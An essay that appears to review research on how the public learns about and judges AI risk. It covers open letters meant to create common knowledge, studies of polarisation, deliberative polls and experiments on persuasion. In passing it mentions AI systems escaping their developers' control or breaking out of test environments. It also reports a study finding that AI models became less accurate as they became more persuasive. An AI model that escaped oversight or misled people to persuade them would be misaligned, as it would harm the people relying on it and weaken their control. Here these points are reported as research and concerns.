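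For example, a government office might test an AI system that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Its engineers find that the system wrongly stops payments to 2% of claimants, compared with 3% for human staff, so they recommend it. A claimant would also ask how long it takes to get a wrongly stopped payment back. If it takes two days with human staff and six weeks with the AI system, then for every 100 claimants, the total time without payments rises from 6 days to 84. The engineers' error rates were correct, but they measured the risk by the number of mistakes, while the claimants cared about how long they would go without money.

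Jasanoff's argument is strongest where lay people have experience that experts lack. Nobody has experience of losing control of a superintelligent machine, so lay people can't draw on experience to improve estimates of how likely that is. They can still object to how the risk is framed, for instance by asking who agreed to take it. Cremer and Kemp make this kind of objection when they criticize the values hidden in the definition of existential risk.

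Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts handle implementation. He says new ways of consulting citizens helped raise trust in Taiwan's government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic well, so consultation may explain only a little of the rise.

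### Two public appeals that rely on common knowledge

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence. The ban could end only after there was scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk*, about the risk of extinction, had a similar purpose.

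The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. That range matters if the aim is common knowledge. A Republican politician who had worried privately about AI could now see that prominent people on his own side shared the worry, and that his colleagues could see this too.

Requiring public buy-in would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. That makes sense if people have a right to consent to such a change, but not if the only aim is to judge safety accurately. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or whose counts. One reader might accept a 55% majority in an American poll, while another would insist on asking people in India and Nigeria, who would also be affected.

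The second appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone.

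John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down. Both comments are in the copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of the 1,134 people on that copy, nearly a quarter (267) had signed anonymously, as one would expect if people feared standing out. An anonymous signature also gives a hesitant colleague less encouragement than a named one.

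In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The other employees didn't necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen it. The signatories included several chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, and a few people in such positions can influence a company more than thousands of junior staff can. Anthropic and OpenAI also both endorsed the letter.

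It is less clear what everyone now knows. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" because he suspected that the public would think of AI systems breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because it brought in more people.

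This defence leaves out a drawback of ambiguity. In Chwe's account, common knowledge depends on people knowing both that others received a message and how they understood it. A vague letter can show 1,200 people that they all want something called pacing, but not whether the others would accept a six-month halt. The letter could still be enough to begin work on monitoring tools, which was all the signatories had requested.

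Others soon made similar appeals. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. "Pacing the Frontier" may have encouraged them, but they also cited AI systems' alarming behaviour, which could have led them to write a similar letter independently.

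### Bad policies, rival states and manufactured consent

Common knowledge can also help people coordinate on a bad policy. Chwe notes that a public execution could display a king's power or give the crowd a chance to revolt. People may join an arrangement they dislike because being left out would be worse. Luke Drago, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. If a frightened public united behind one of those proposals, its unity would make the mistake harder to correct.

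Defenders can reply that people are already coordinated on one policy, racing, because each company expects the others to race. Common knowledge also helps people abandon bad arrangements, as it did with footbinding. But footbinding had already lasted 1,000 years, so it would be unwise to count on abandoning a bad policy quickly. It would be safer to give any slowdown an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win the argument again to renew it and its opponents don't have to organise a majority to end it.

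Rival states are a more serious difficulty. Axios reports fears that an American slowdown would let China take the lead, and voters may share them. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Some of the same people probably also want slow development. Even a united American public couldn't make a slowdown work if it also needed China to join. If American companies had a 95% chance of joining and China had a 50% chance, the chance of both joining would be 47.5%, still below the 60% in the example.

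The usual reply is that public support makes a government's promises more credible abroad, and that hostile governments have reached agreements before, including the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. A Chinese official who saw lasting support for a slowdown in both American parties would have more reason to expect the next president to honour it. But this reassurance may go only one way, because authoritarian governments tend to censor the public communications that create common knowledge. Americans would therefore learn much less from apparent public support in China, and would need inspections or another way to check China's compliance. Public understanding can help fund these checks but can't replace them.

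Consent can also be manufactured. The Future of Life Institute released its survey together with its statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents supported the current state of unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the first figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because some of the 95% may have been undecided or wanted both regulation and a race. Companies can influence appeals too. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that many readers would have taken as pressure from employees on their employers.

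Even a panel of ordinary citizens would depend on whoever briefed it. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans select three "constitutions", documents setting out the values that guide an AI system's behaviour. Companies seeking federal contracts would have to train their systems on one of them. The citizens would first have three months of instruction, with material compiled by AI experts in government and industry. If the companies helped to write the lessons, they might get the constitution they wanted along with the public's apparent approval.

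The best protection is to have people with opposing interests ask the questions and write the briefings. On regulation, at least, another survey supports the institute's findings. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The center is part of a university and wasn't promoting a ban. Its result makes it unlikely that campaigners invented the demand for regulation, but doesn't show whether the same people would accept slower medical research or higher prices to get it.

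### Observations that would test the argument

Researchers could test the claim about misperception with a fairly cheap survey that asks people whether they support safety tests or a slowdown, and what share of other people they think do. If most people's guesses were accurate, pluralistic ignorance couldn't explain why they do so little. If the guesses were much too low, researchers could repeat the Oaxaca experiment with the true figures. Residents of some towns would get the figures in private letters, and residents of others would hear them at a public meeting or in a broadcast that everyone knew the whole town was watching. If the argument is right, more people in the second group would write to their representatives. If the letters worked just as well, the information alone was enough, and if neither method worked, people's passivity has some other cause.

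If the companies all promised to limit the speed of development, with no penalty for breaking the promise but enough monitoring for each to see what the others were doing, their conduct would show which of the two games they are in. In a coordination problem, each company would keep its promise as long as the others kept theirs, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, companies would start to break it even while their rivals were complying. A letter would not stop them without penalties, however many people signed it.

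## Does learning about a technology improve people's judgement of it?

The case for educating the public depends on people judging a technology better once they know more about it. Scientists and governments long assumed that they would. Surveys in the 1980s found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, at a time when officials feared that public suspicion of science would lead to cuts in research funding. Many concluded that people opposed technologies such as nuclear energy out of ignorance and fear, and would agree with experts if they understood the science. Critics call this belief the deficit model.

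The deficit model mixes the claim that learning about a technology makes people more favourable to it with the claim that learning improves their judgement of it. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim, which requires only an opinion survey. But someone who learns that a reactor design is unsafe and turns against it has improved their judgement, even though their answers to an attitude survey would suggest that public education had failed.

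*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 onwards. The surveys tested knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked for opinions of science in general or of particular technologies. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the paper found that a person whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had an opinion about 0.08 standard deviations more favourable, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

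The link was stronger for opinions of science in general, at 0.14. But general science knowledge was almost unrelated to opinions of genetically modified (GM) food, and people who knew more were slightly less favourable on questions about environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted opinions of GM food somewhat better than general science knowledge did, at about 0.07. If AI is similar, a person's score on a general science quiz would barely predict their opinion of it.

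A later survey of about 149,000 people extended the finding to poorer countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more science thought better of it in all of the 144 countries except Morocco. The average effect, 0.16, was close to the earlier 0.14. But the test of knowledge was crude, because one of its three questions asked only whether people had heard of vaccines.

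Neither study shows that knowledge changes attitudes, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Even when students both learn and change their minds, the learning may not be the reason. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* describes research in which the students whose understanding of genetics and evolution improved most also became more accepting of evolution. When researchers looked more closely, the students who accepted evolution could not give evidence for it.

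### When more knowledge goes with more disagreement

Few Americans in the 2000s knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, so researchers could study opinions of it as they formed. People who claimed to know something about it were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and some commentators expected support to grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues, tested this with an experiment on about 1,850 Americans. Some received no information, and others read a balanced account of the possible risks and benefits.

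About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion about whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Reading a balanced account made people disagree more. Compared with people who had read nothing, readers with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to admire commerce and dislike restrictions on it, saw more benefit. Readers with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for social ills, saw more risk. Familiarity had seemed to produce support because people with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to like it. The surveys that Allum and colleagues combined could mislead in the same way, since adjusting for age, sex and education doesn't remove differences in values.

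*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises a second experiment, in which people read arguments attributed to fictional experts. They tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When they saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate, their views converged. A campaign about AI that relied on spokespeople from one political camp could therefore divide the public even if its statements were true. It might do better with a businessman and an environmentalist who both want inspections, and a similar pair who oppose them.

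Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in opinions on climate change, which Americans had been arguing about for years. For *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, they tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and numeracy, and asked them to rate the seriousness of climate change from 0 to 10. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried on average (the correlations were −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy). Among hierarchical individualists, higher scorers were less worried, and among egalitarian communitarians they were slightly more worried, so the two groups disagreed most among the highest scorers. These results contradict the deficit model, which predicts that the highest scorers would be the most worried and the most united.

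Kahan's explanation resembles the one Downs and Caplan gave for voters' ignorance and errors. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues can do that person a lot of harm. People therefore have a reason to use whatever skill they have to defend their group's position, and more skilful people defend it better.

*Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) used responses to the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, to check whether the pattern extended to other subjects. People with more education and greater science literacy were more sharply divided by politics on climate change, and by both politics and religion on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. The study found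 little sign of this political or religious polarization on GM food or nanotechnology.

The result for nanotechnology doesn't match Kahan and Rejeski's warning that it was poised to follow nuclear power into political conflict. Their experiment showed how people could divide over it, but the public mostly hadn't. Perhaps this was because no party had taken up the issue and few people were reading about it. That would fit Hanson's view that a policy is safest from partisanship while neither side has noticed it. This suggests that the timing of education about AI matters. Schools that explain how AI systems work before the parties take sides may avoid a division that the same lessons would widen five years later.

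### What the polarisation studies leave open

Surveys such as these compare different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learn more. A well-educated Republican and a well-educated Democrat may disagree more than their less educated neighbours do simply because they follow politics more closely and know what their parties think. In that case, teaching them climate science needn't make them disagree more.

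In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested whether people use their skill with numbers selectively to support their political views. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. When the same numbers were about gun control and crime, people good with numbers were more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics, and they showed more of this bias than people who were bad with numbers.

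A later study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. People may still reason in favour of their own side, but it is no longer safe to assume that people with greater numerical ability do so more than others.

Experiments also suggest that some kinds of teaching bring people closer to the facts whatever their politics. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) found that hardly any Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction on the mechanism improved both liberals' and conservatives' understanding and made them more likely to accept that the climate is changing. A short list of well-chosen statistics had a similar effect on acceptance, but misleading statistics reduced it.

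Learning therefore doesn't always polarise people, and the claim that it usually does rests mostly on comparisons that can't show that learning is the cause. People's loyalties may also sway their judgement less when they read an explanation of how something works than when they read a list of risks and benefits, which they have to weigh for themselves. For AI, explaining why a system can pass a safety test without being safe might work better than listing experts who are worried, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

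### Good information and poor choices

Even if the public agreed on the facts, people would still have to decide what to do about several dangers at once. Existential risks make this harder because humanity has to survive all of them.

A hypothetical government has $100 million to spend against two independent disasters, either of which would end humanity. Disaster A has a 60% chance of happening and disaster B a 40% chance, and spending all the money on either one would reduce its probability by 30 percentage points. Any division of the money would prevent the same number of disasters on average, but humanity needs to survive both, so its chance of survival is the product of the two separate survival chances. The government should spend on A first, because reducing that risk helps only if humanity survives B, which is 60% likely before any spending, while reducing the risk from B helps only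 if humanity survives A, which is 40% likely. It should start spending on B only when the two survival chances are equal. The best plan puts about $83 million into A and $17 million into B. This gives a 65% chance of surviving each disaster and a 42.3% chance of surviving both, compared with 41.3% for an even split and 36% if all the money goes to B.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derive the general rule. Let s be the current chance of surviving a risk, and let a be its addressability, meaning the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance. They call the ratio c = s/a the risk's "complacency". Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. As its survival chance improves, its ratio rises, and when it reaches the next lowest ratio, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios rise together.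 If k risks end up with funding, and c̄ is the average of their original ratios, the share of the budget for each is

v = 1/k + (c̄ − c).

In the example, the ratios are 1.33 for A and 2 for B, so A's share is 0.5 + (1.67 − 1.33), or about 83%.

Elga and colleagues gave Americans a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three disasters, telling them exactly how likely each disaster was and how much the money would help. They analysed the choices of the 2,072 people who passed a comprehension check. In the first experiment, people spread the money too evenly. On a scale where 0 means spending everything on one risk and 1.10 means an equal three-way split, people's plans averaged 1.03, while the best plans averaged 0.83.

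In a simple model fitted to their choices, people also gave the current chance of surviving each risk only about a quarter of the weight it needed, and addressability about four fifths. So they understood fairly well that money should go where it does most good, but not that it does more good against the risks humanity is least likely to survive. In another version, the instructions included the factor by which spending the whole budget on a risk would multiply the chance of surviving it. People's choices didn't improve, and 59% failed the check on understanding, compared with about a third in the other versions.

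These participants had better information than any voter will have about AI or engineered viruses, so ignorance of the facts can't explain their mistakes. The harm from such mistakes varies. An even split in the example above loses one percentage point. But if disaster A were 90% likely and the money could cut that by 20 points, while B were 10% likely and the money could cut that by only 5, spending everything on A would give humanity a 27% chance of survival, and an even split would give it 18.5%.

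Elga and colleagues conclude that teaching decision-makers to compare existential risks could be unexpectedly valuable. Their experiments don't establish that, because participants received a useful number but no instruction in how to use it. Their other suggestion, which may be more practical, is that analysts draw up complete spending plans and label each with the total risk that would remain, so that nobody choosing between them would have to do the multiplication. Experts would then do the calculation and the public or its representatives would judge the result, much as Dewey wanted. Elga and colleagues tested only lay people, but officials who set budgets may make the same errors.

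### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics accept that warnings about AI change people's minds, but think they draw attention away from more urgent problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

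Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The warnings about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

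One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no such effect, and people in all of its groups thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

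Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make individuals less concerned about bias or lost jobs. But critics who worry about distraction are often worried about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space. An individual can rate every danger as serious, so an experiment on individual readers can't show which issues legislators and editors would drop to make room for extinction risk.

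### An hour with one side of the argument

A longer encounter can change people's minds more. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a science educator in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

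Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
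|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. Before the event, people who knew the subject well and people who didn't gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew it well tended to give lower ones. Newcomers may have moved most because they had the most to learn, or because they were least able to notice weak points in the argument. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. Still, if their view is a guide to the truth, the event moved newcomers away from it.

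The six-point rise doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. It brought the average estimate closer to the truth only if the true probability is above 53.7%, the midpoint between the two averages. Soares thinks it is well above that, but most AI researchers think it is far lower. In a 2023 survey that asked them almost the same question, without the condition that development would be unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same audience's average by six points, and that would have counted as a success in a similar survey too.

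Kestin and Soares also found that people, especially newcomers, became more confident, which they interpret as a sign of greater clarity. Listening to a confident speaker could equally have caused this. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found that people with strong views about science tend to believe they understand it, and that this belief is sometimes unjustified.

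Soares also has a stake in the result, since he leads MIRI's campaign, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The survey was anonymous, and the paper discusses its self-selected audience and the social pressure to agree with a speaker. But the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the reported average rise is too high. The study is reasonable evidence that newcomers who choose to attend such a talk often leave more worried. That is useful to a campaigner, but it is little evidence of whether the added worry is justified.

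### What the public has to learn from

Most people will learn about AI from the news, films and one another, and few will spend an hour hearing both sides of the argument. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI in British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Someone who read those articles could have learned a lot about AI companies' products without learning much about how anyone checked them.

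Coverage of AI became more alarming after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist stories often take up the theme of existential risk, but these stories don't necessarily explain it well. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular ideas about AI came largely from science fiction and distracted people from what the technology could actually do. Someone who pictures the danger as a robot army will look for the wrong warning signs, and may not worry about software because it has no body.

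Campaigners have their own reasons to simplify. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would help them mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 (three on each of six themes), and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and did badly in almost every group, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

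This method only compares messages with one another, so the least compelling theme could still persuade many people. Wording also matters a great deal because each theme has only three messages. One odd sentence about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. A larger problem is that compelling messages aren't necessarily informative. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories such as a suicide linked to a chatbot partly because they are easy to recall, while accepting that people may then overestimate how often such events happen. That makes them what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs.

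The strategy could also produce the wrong policy. Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about catastrophe, and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for measures against AI's risks in general. But a retraining grant may satisfy a voter who is worried about her job, and an age limit on chatbots may satisfy a worried parent. Neither measure addresses the risk of a system escaping its developers' control, and voters who know only about the nearer harms would have no reason to notice that the law left this risk out.

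Even a message that seems certain to reassure people can fail. Kahan and Rejeski report that in a third nanotechnology experiment, people who read about uses of the technology against arsenic in water or biological weapons came to see nanotechnology as riskier. The frightening subject seems to have affected their view of the remedy. AI companies that advertise their systems as a defence against hackers might likewise make people see AI as riskier.

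*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Inexpensive, patient and persuasive AI tutors could make Downs's twenty hours of reading unnecessary, but the same systems could spread a false account at the same low cost.

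Earlier experiments give reasons for both hope and concern. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, which is also what a good teacher does. People talking to such a system therefore can't easily tell whether they are learning or being misled, since they can feel they have learned something in either case.

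### Measuring judgement instead of opinion

To measure whether people's judgement has improved, researchers would have to ask questions that an informed person would answer differently from someone who is only afraid. They could collect statements about AI that independent tests have confirmed or refuted, half describing real dangers and half describing false alarms. A real danger might be that a certain model helps untrained people break into computers, and a false alarm might be that a certain model secretly copies itself onto users' phones. The invented results below show why both kinds are necessary.

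| | Real dangers recognised | False alarms rejected | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After a frightening talk | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| After a good lesson | 80% | 80% | 80% |

People who heard the talk have become more willing to believe in any danger, and are wrong as often as before. If the researchers asked only about real dangers, the talk would look as successful as the lesson. A reassuring talk from an AI company would make people more willing to dismiss any danger, and it would look educational if the researchers asked only about false alarms.

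The researchers would randomly assign people to hear a worried expert, a sceptical one, a balanced briefing that both had approved, or a talk on an unrelated subject. Both experts would have to accept the questions beforehand, so that neither could complain about them afterwards. A second test some months later, with new questions, would show whether people had learned something they could apply or had only remembered the answers. Deliberative polls already survey people before and after a balanced briefing, and could add such questions at little cost.

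Participants could give probabilities for questions that don't have an answer yet. One simple scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64. To test whether charts of recent progress improve the public's forecasts of when AI will reliably complete eight-hour tasks, researchers could show the charts to half of a random sample and compare the two halves' scores.

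The researchers should also score people with different politics separately. If learning improves judgement, both conservatives and liberals should become more accurate, and their answers to factual questions should move closer together. They might still disagree as much as before about whether to slow AI down, since that depends on what they value as well as what they know.

Finally, the study could test whether people keep what they have learned when someone tries to talk them out of it. Each participant would discuss several statements with a persuasive AI system, which would argue for the truth on some and for a falsehood on others. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Suppose that before the lesson, the system could move people 10 points towards either a truth or a falsehood. If it could still move them 10 points towards the truth after the lesson, but only 3 towards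 a falsehood, they would have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If both figures fell to 3, they would only have become harder to persuade of anything, true or false.

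## What citizens conclude about AI when they are given time and evidence

Hardly anyone who answers a poll about AI has spent an hour studying the subject first. When the research firm Magellan Strategies surveyed nearly 1,400 registered voters in Colorado in late summer 2026, two thirds had an unfavourable opinion of AI. Their reasons included job losses, incorrect answers and the environmental cost of data centres, according to KUNC's *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (2026). They might have answered differently after hearing good arguments on both sides and questioning a few experts. Organisers of mini-publics try to find out whether people do, by giving citizens chosen by lot time to hear the arguments and question experts.

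### How a mini-public works

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). Organisers first survey a random sample of the population. Participants then read or watch a briefing checked by people with different views and discuss it in small, randomly assigned groups. Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original survey again. They don't have to reach a joint verdict, so anyone who still disagrees with the rest can say so in the survey.

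In October 2025, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University held a deliberative poll on a 2024 Colorado law covering AI systems that help decide things such as who gets a job or a loan. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national group of 202 participants and a Colorado group of 52. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build and use such systems. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, who did not take part.

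The control groups matter because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the poll. Suppose support for compulsory audits rises from 60% to 72% among participants, but news of a scandal raises it from 60% to 65% in the control group. The deliberation then accounts for about seven of the twelve points. Such estimates are rough when the groups are small. With the national group sizes, the difference between two percentages near 50% is uncertain by about nine points either way, and with the Colorado group sizes, by about eighteen. Tracking each person's change reduces the uncertainty, but a group of 52 is still too small to detect any but large shifts.

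A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer, often several weekends, and its members write recommendations and vote on them. Organisers typically send out thousands of invitations and choose among the people who accept, so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, region and education. It may still be unrepresentative in other ways. For example, people who already worry about AI might be more willing to give up their weekends to discuss it. Assemblies can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and often only 100 to 200 people can join one, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026).

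### What participants wanted

Meta paid for one of the largest deliberative polls on AI. In 2023 it asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants considered, for example, how human a chatbot should seem and which sources it should use. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that more of them saw AI positively afterwards. Meta said that majorities in all four countries would accept human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

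*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports on another deliberative poll, with a control group, about governments' use of AI, including in parole decisions. According to Stanford CDDRL's summary, the main finding was that participants became more supportive of using AI after they learned about the particular cases.

In November 2025 another 503 people, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action.

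People in these polls often attached conditions to their support. For example, someone might want a medical AI agent only if a patient can overrule it, but an ordinary survey would have counted that person as for or against. Discussion gave people time to say what would change their minds, which is more useful to a legislator than a general feeling about AI. This partly solves the problem Lippmann saw in elections, that a ballot records a choice but not the reasons for it. However, participants could rate only the proposals they received, and they had few ways to get a better idea onto the final survey.

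Learning about AI does not always make people like it more. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk became more worried on average. That talk was about extinction, whereas Meta's participants were thinking about tools that many of them could already use. People who learn how a chatbot finds its sources learn very little about whether a much more capable system would escape human control.

These polls covered consumer protection, product design and public services, not catastrophic or long-term risk. The Stanford lab's closest poll to that subject may be one from 2021, in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy, including targets for cutting emissions. But climate scientists agree on much more than AI experts do. A balanced briefing on extinction risk would have to explain why informed people's estimates differ so widely. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after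 months of argument, so citizens would be unlikely to settle the question in a weekend.

A mini-public could still help with the part of the question that depends on values, without having to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Its members, perhaps 200 people chosen by lot, could be told to assume in turn that the chance was 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and asked each time how many years' delay in new medicines they would accept to halve it. If most of them would accept five years at 1%, a government could consider that preference together with whichever estimate its advisers found most credible.

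### Who writes the briefing

Whoever prepares the briefing can influence the result without including any false statements. A briefing on AI in hiring might describe a biased system but leave out the biases of human managers, or describe the managers' biases but leave out the system's. Stanford's organisers try to prevent this by having outsiders check the material. For the 2025 forum on agents, the reviewers included academics and two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions.

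Reviewing the briefing protects well against errors and one-sided arguments, but less well against a narrow agenda. Companies including Meta and Microsoft took part in the forum on agents, which asked how companies should develop and deploy agents. Reviewers could make the briefing perfectly fair on that question without anyone discussing whether companies should build the most capable agents at all. It would help to let an organisation that opposes the technology propose one of the questions and let participants add another after the first day.

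In September 2026, 40 residents of Utah discussed AI policy in a citizens' assembly. KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) gives their advice in its headline: "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists". This advice is difficult to follow on AI because many of the experts work for companies that lobby. An assembly that excluded these experts would lose information, so it would do better to hear them alongside people who have no stake in the companies and can question the experts' claims.

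### Does discussion make people more extreme?

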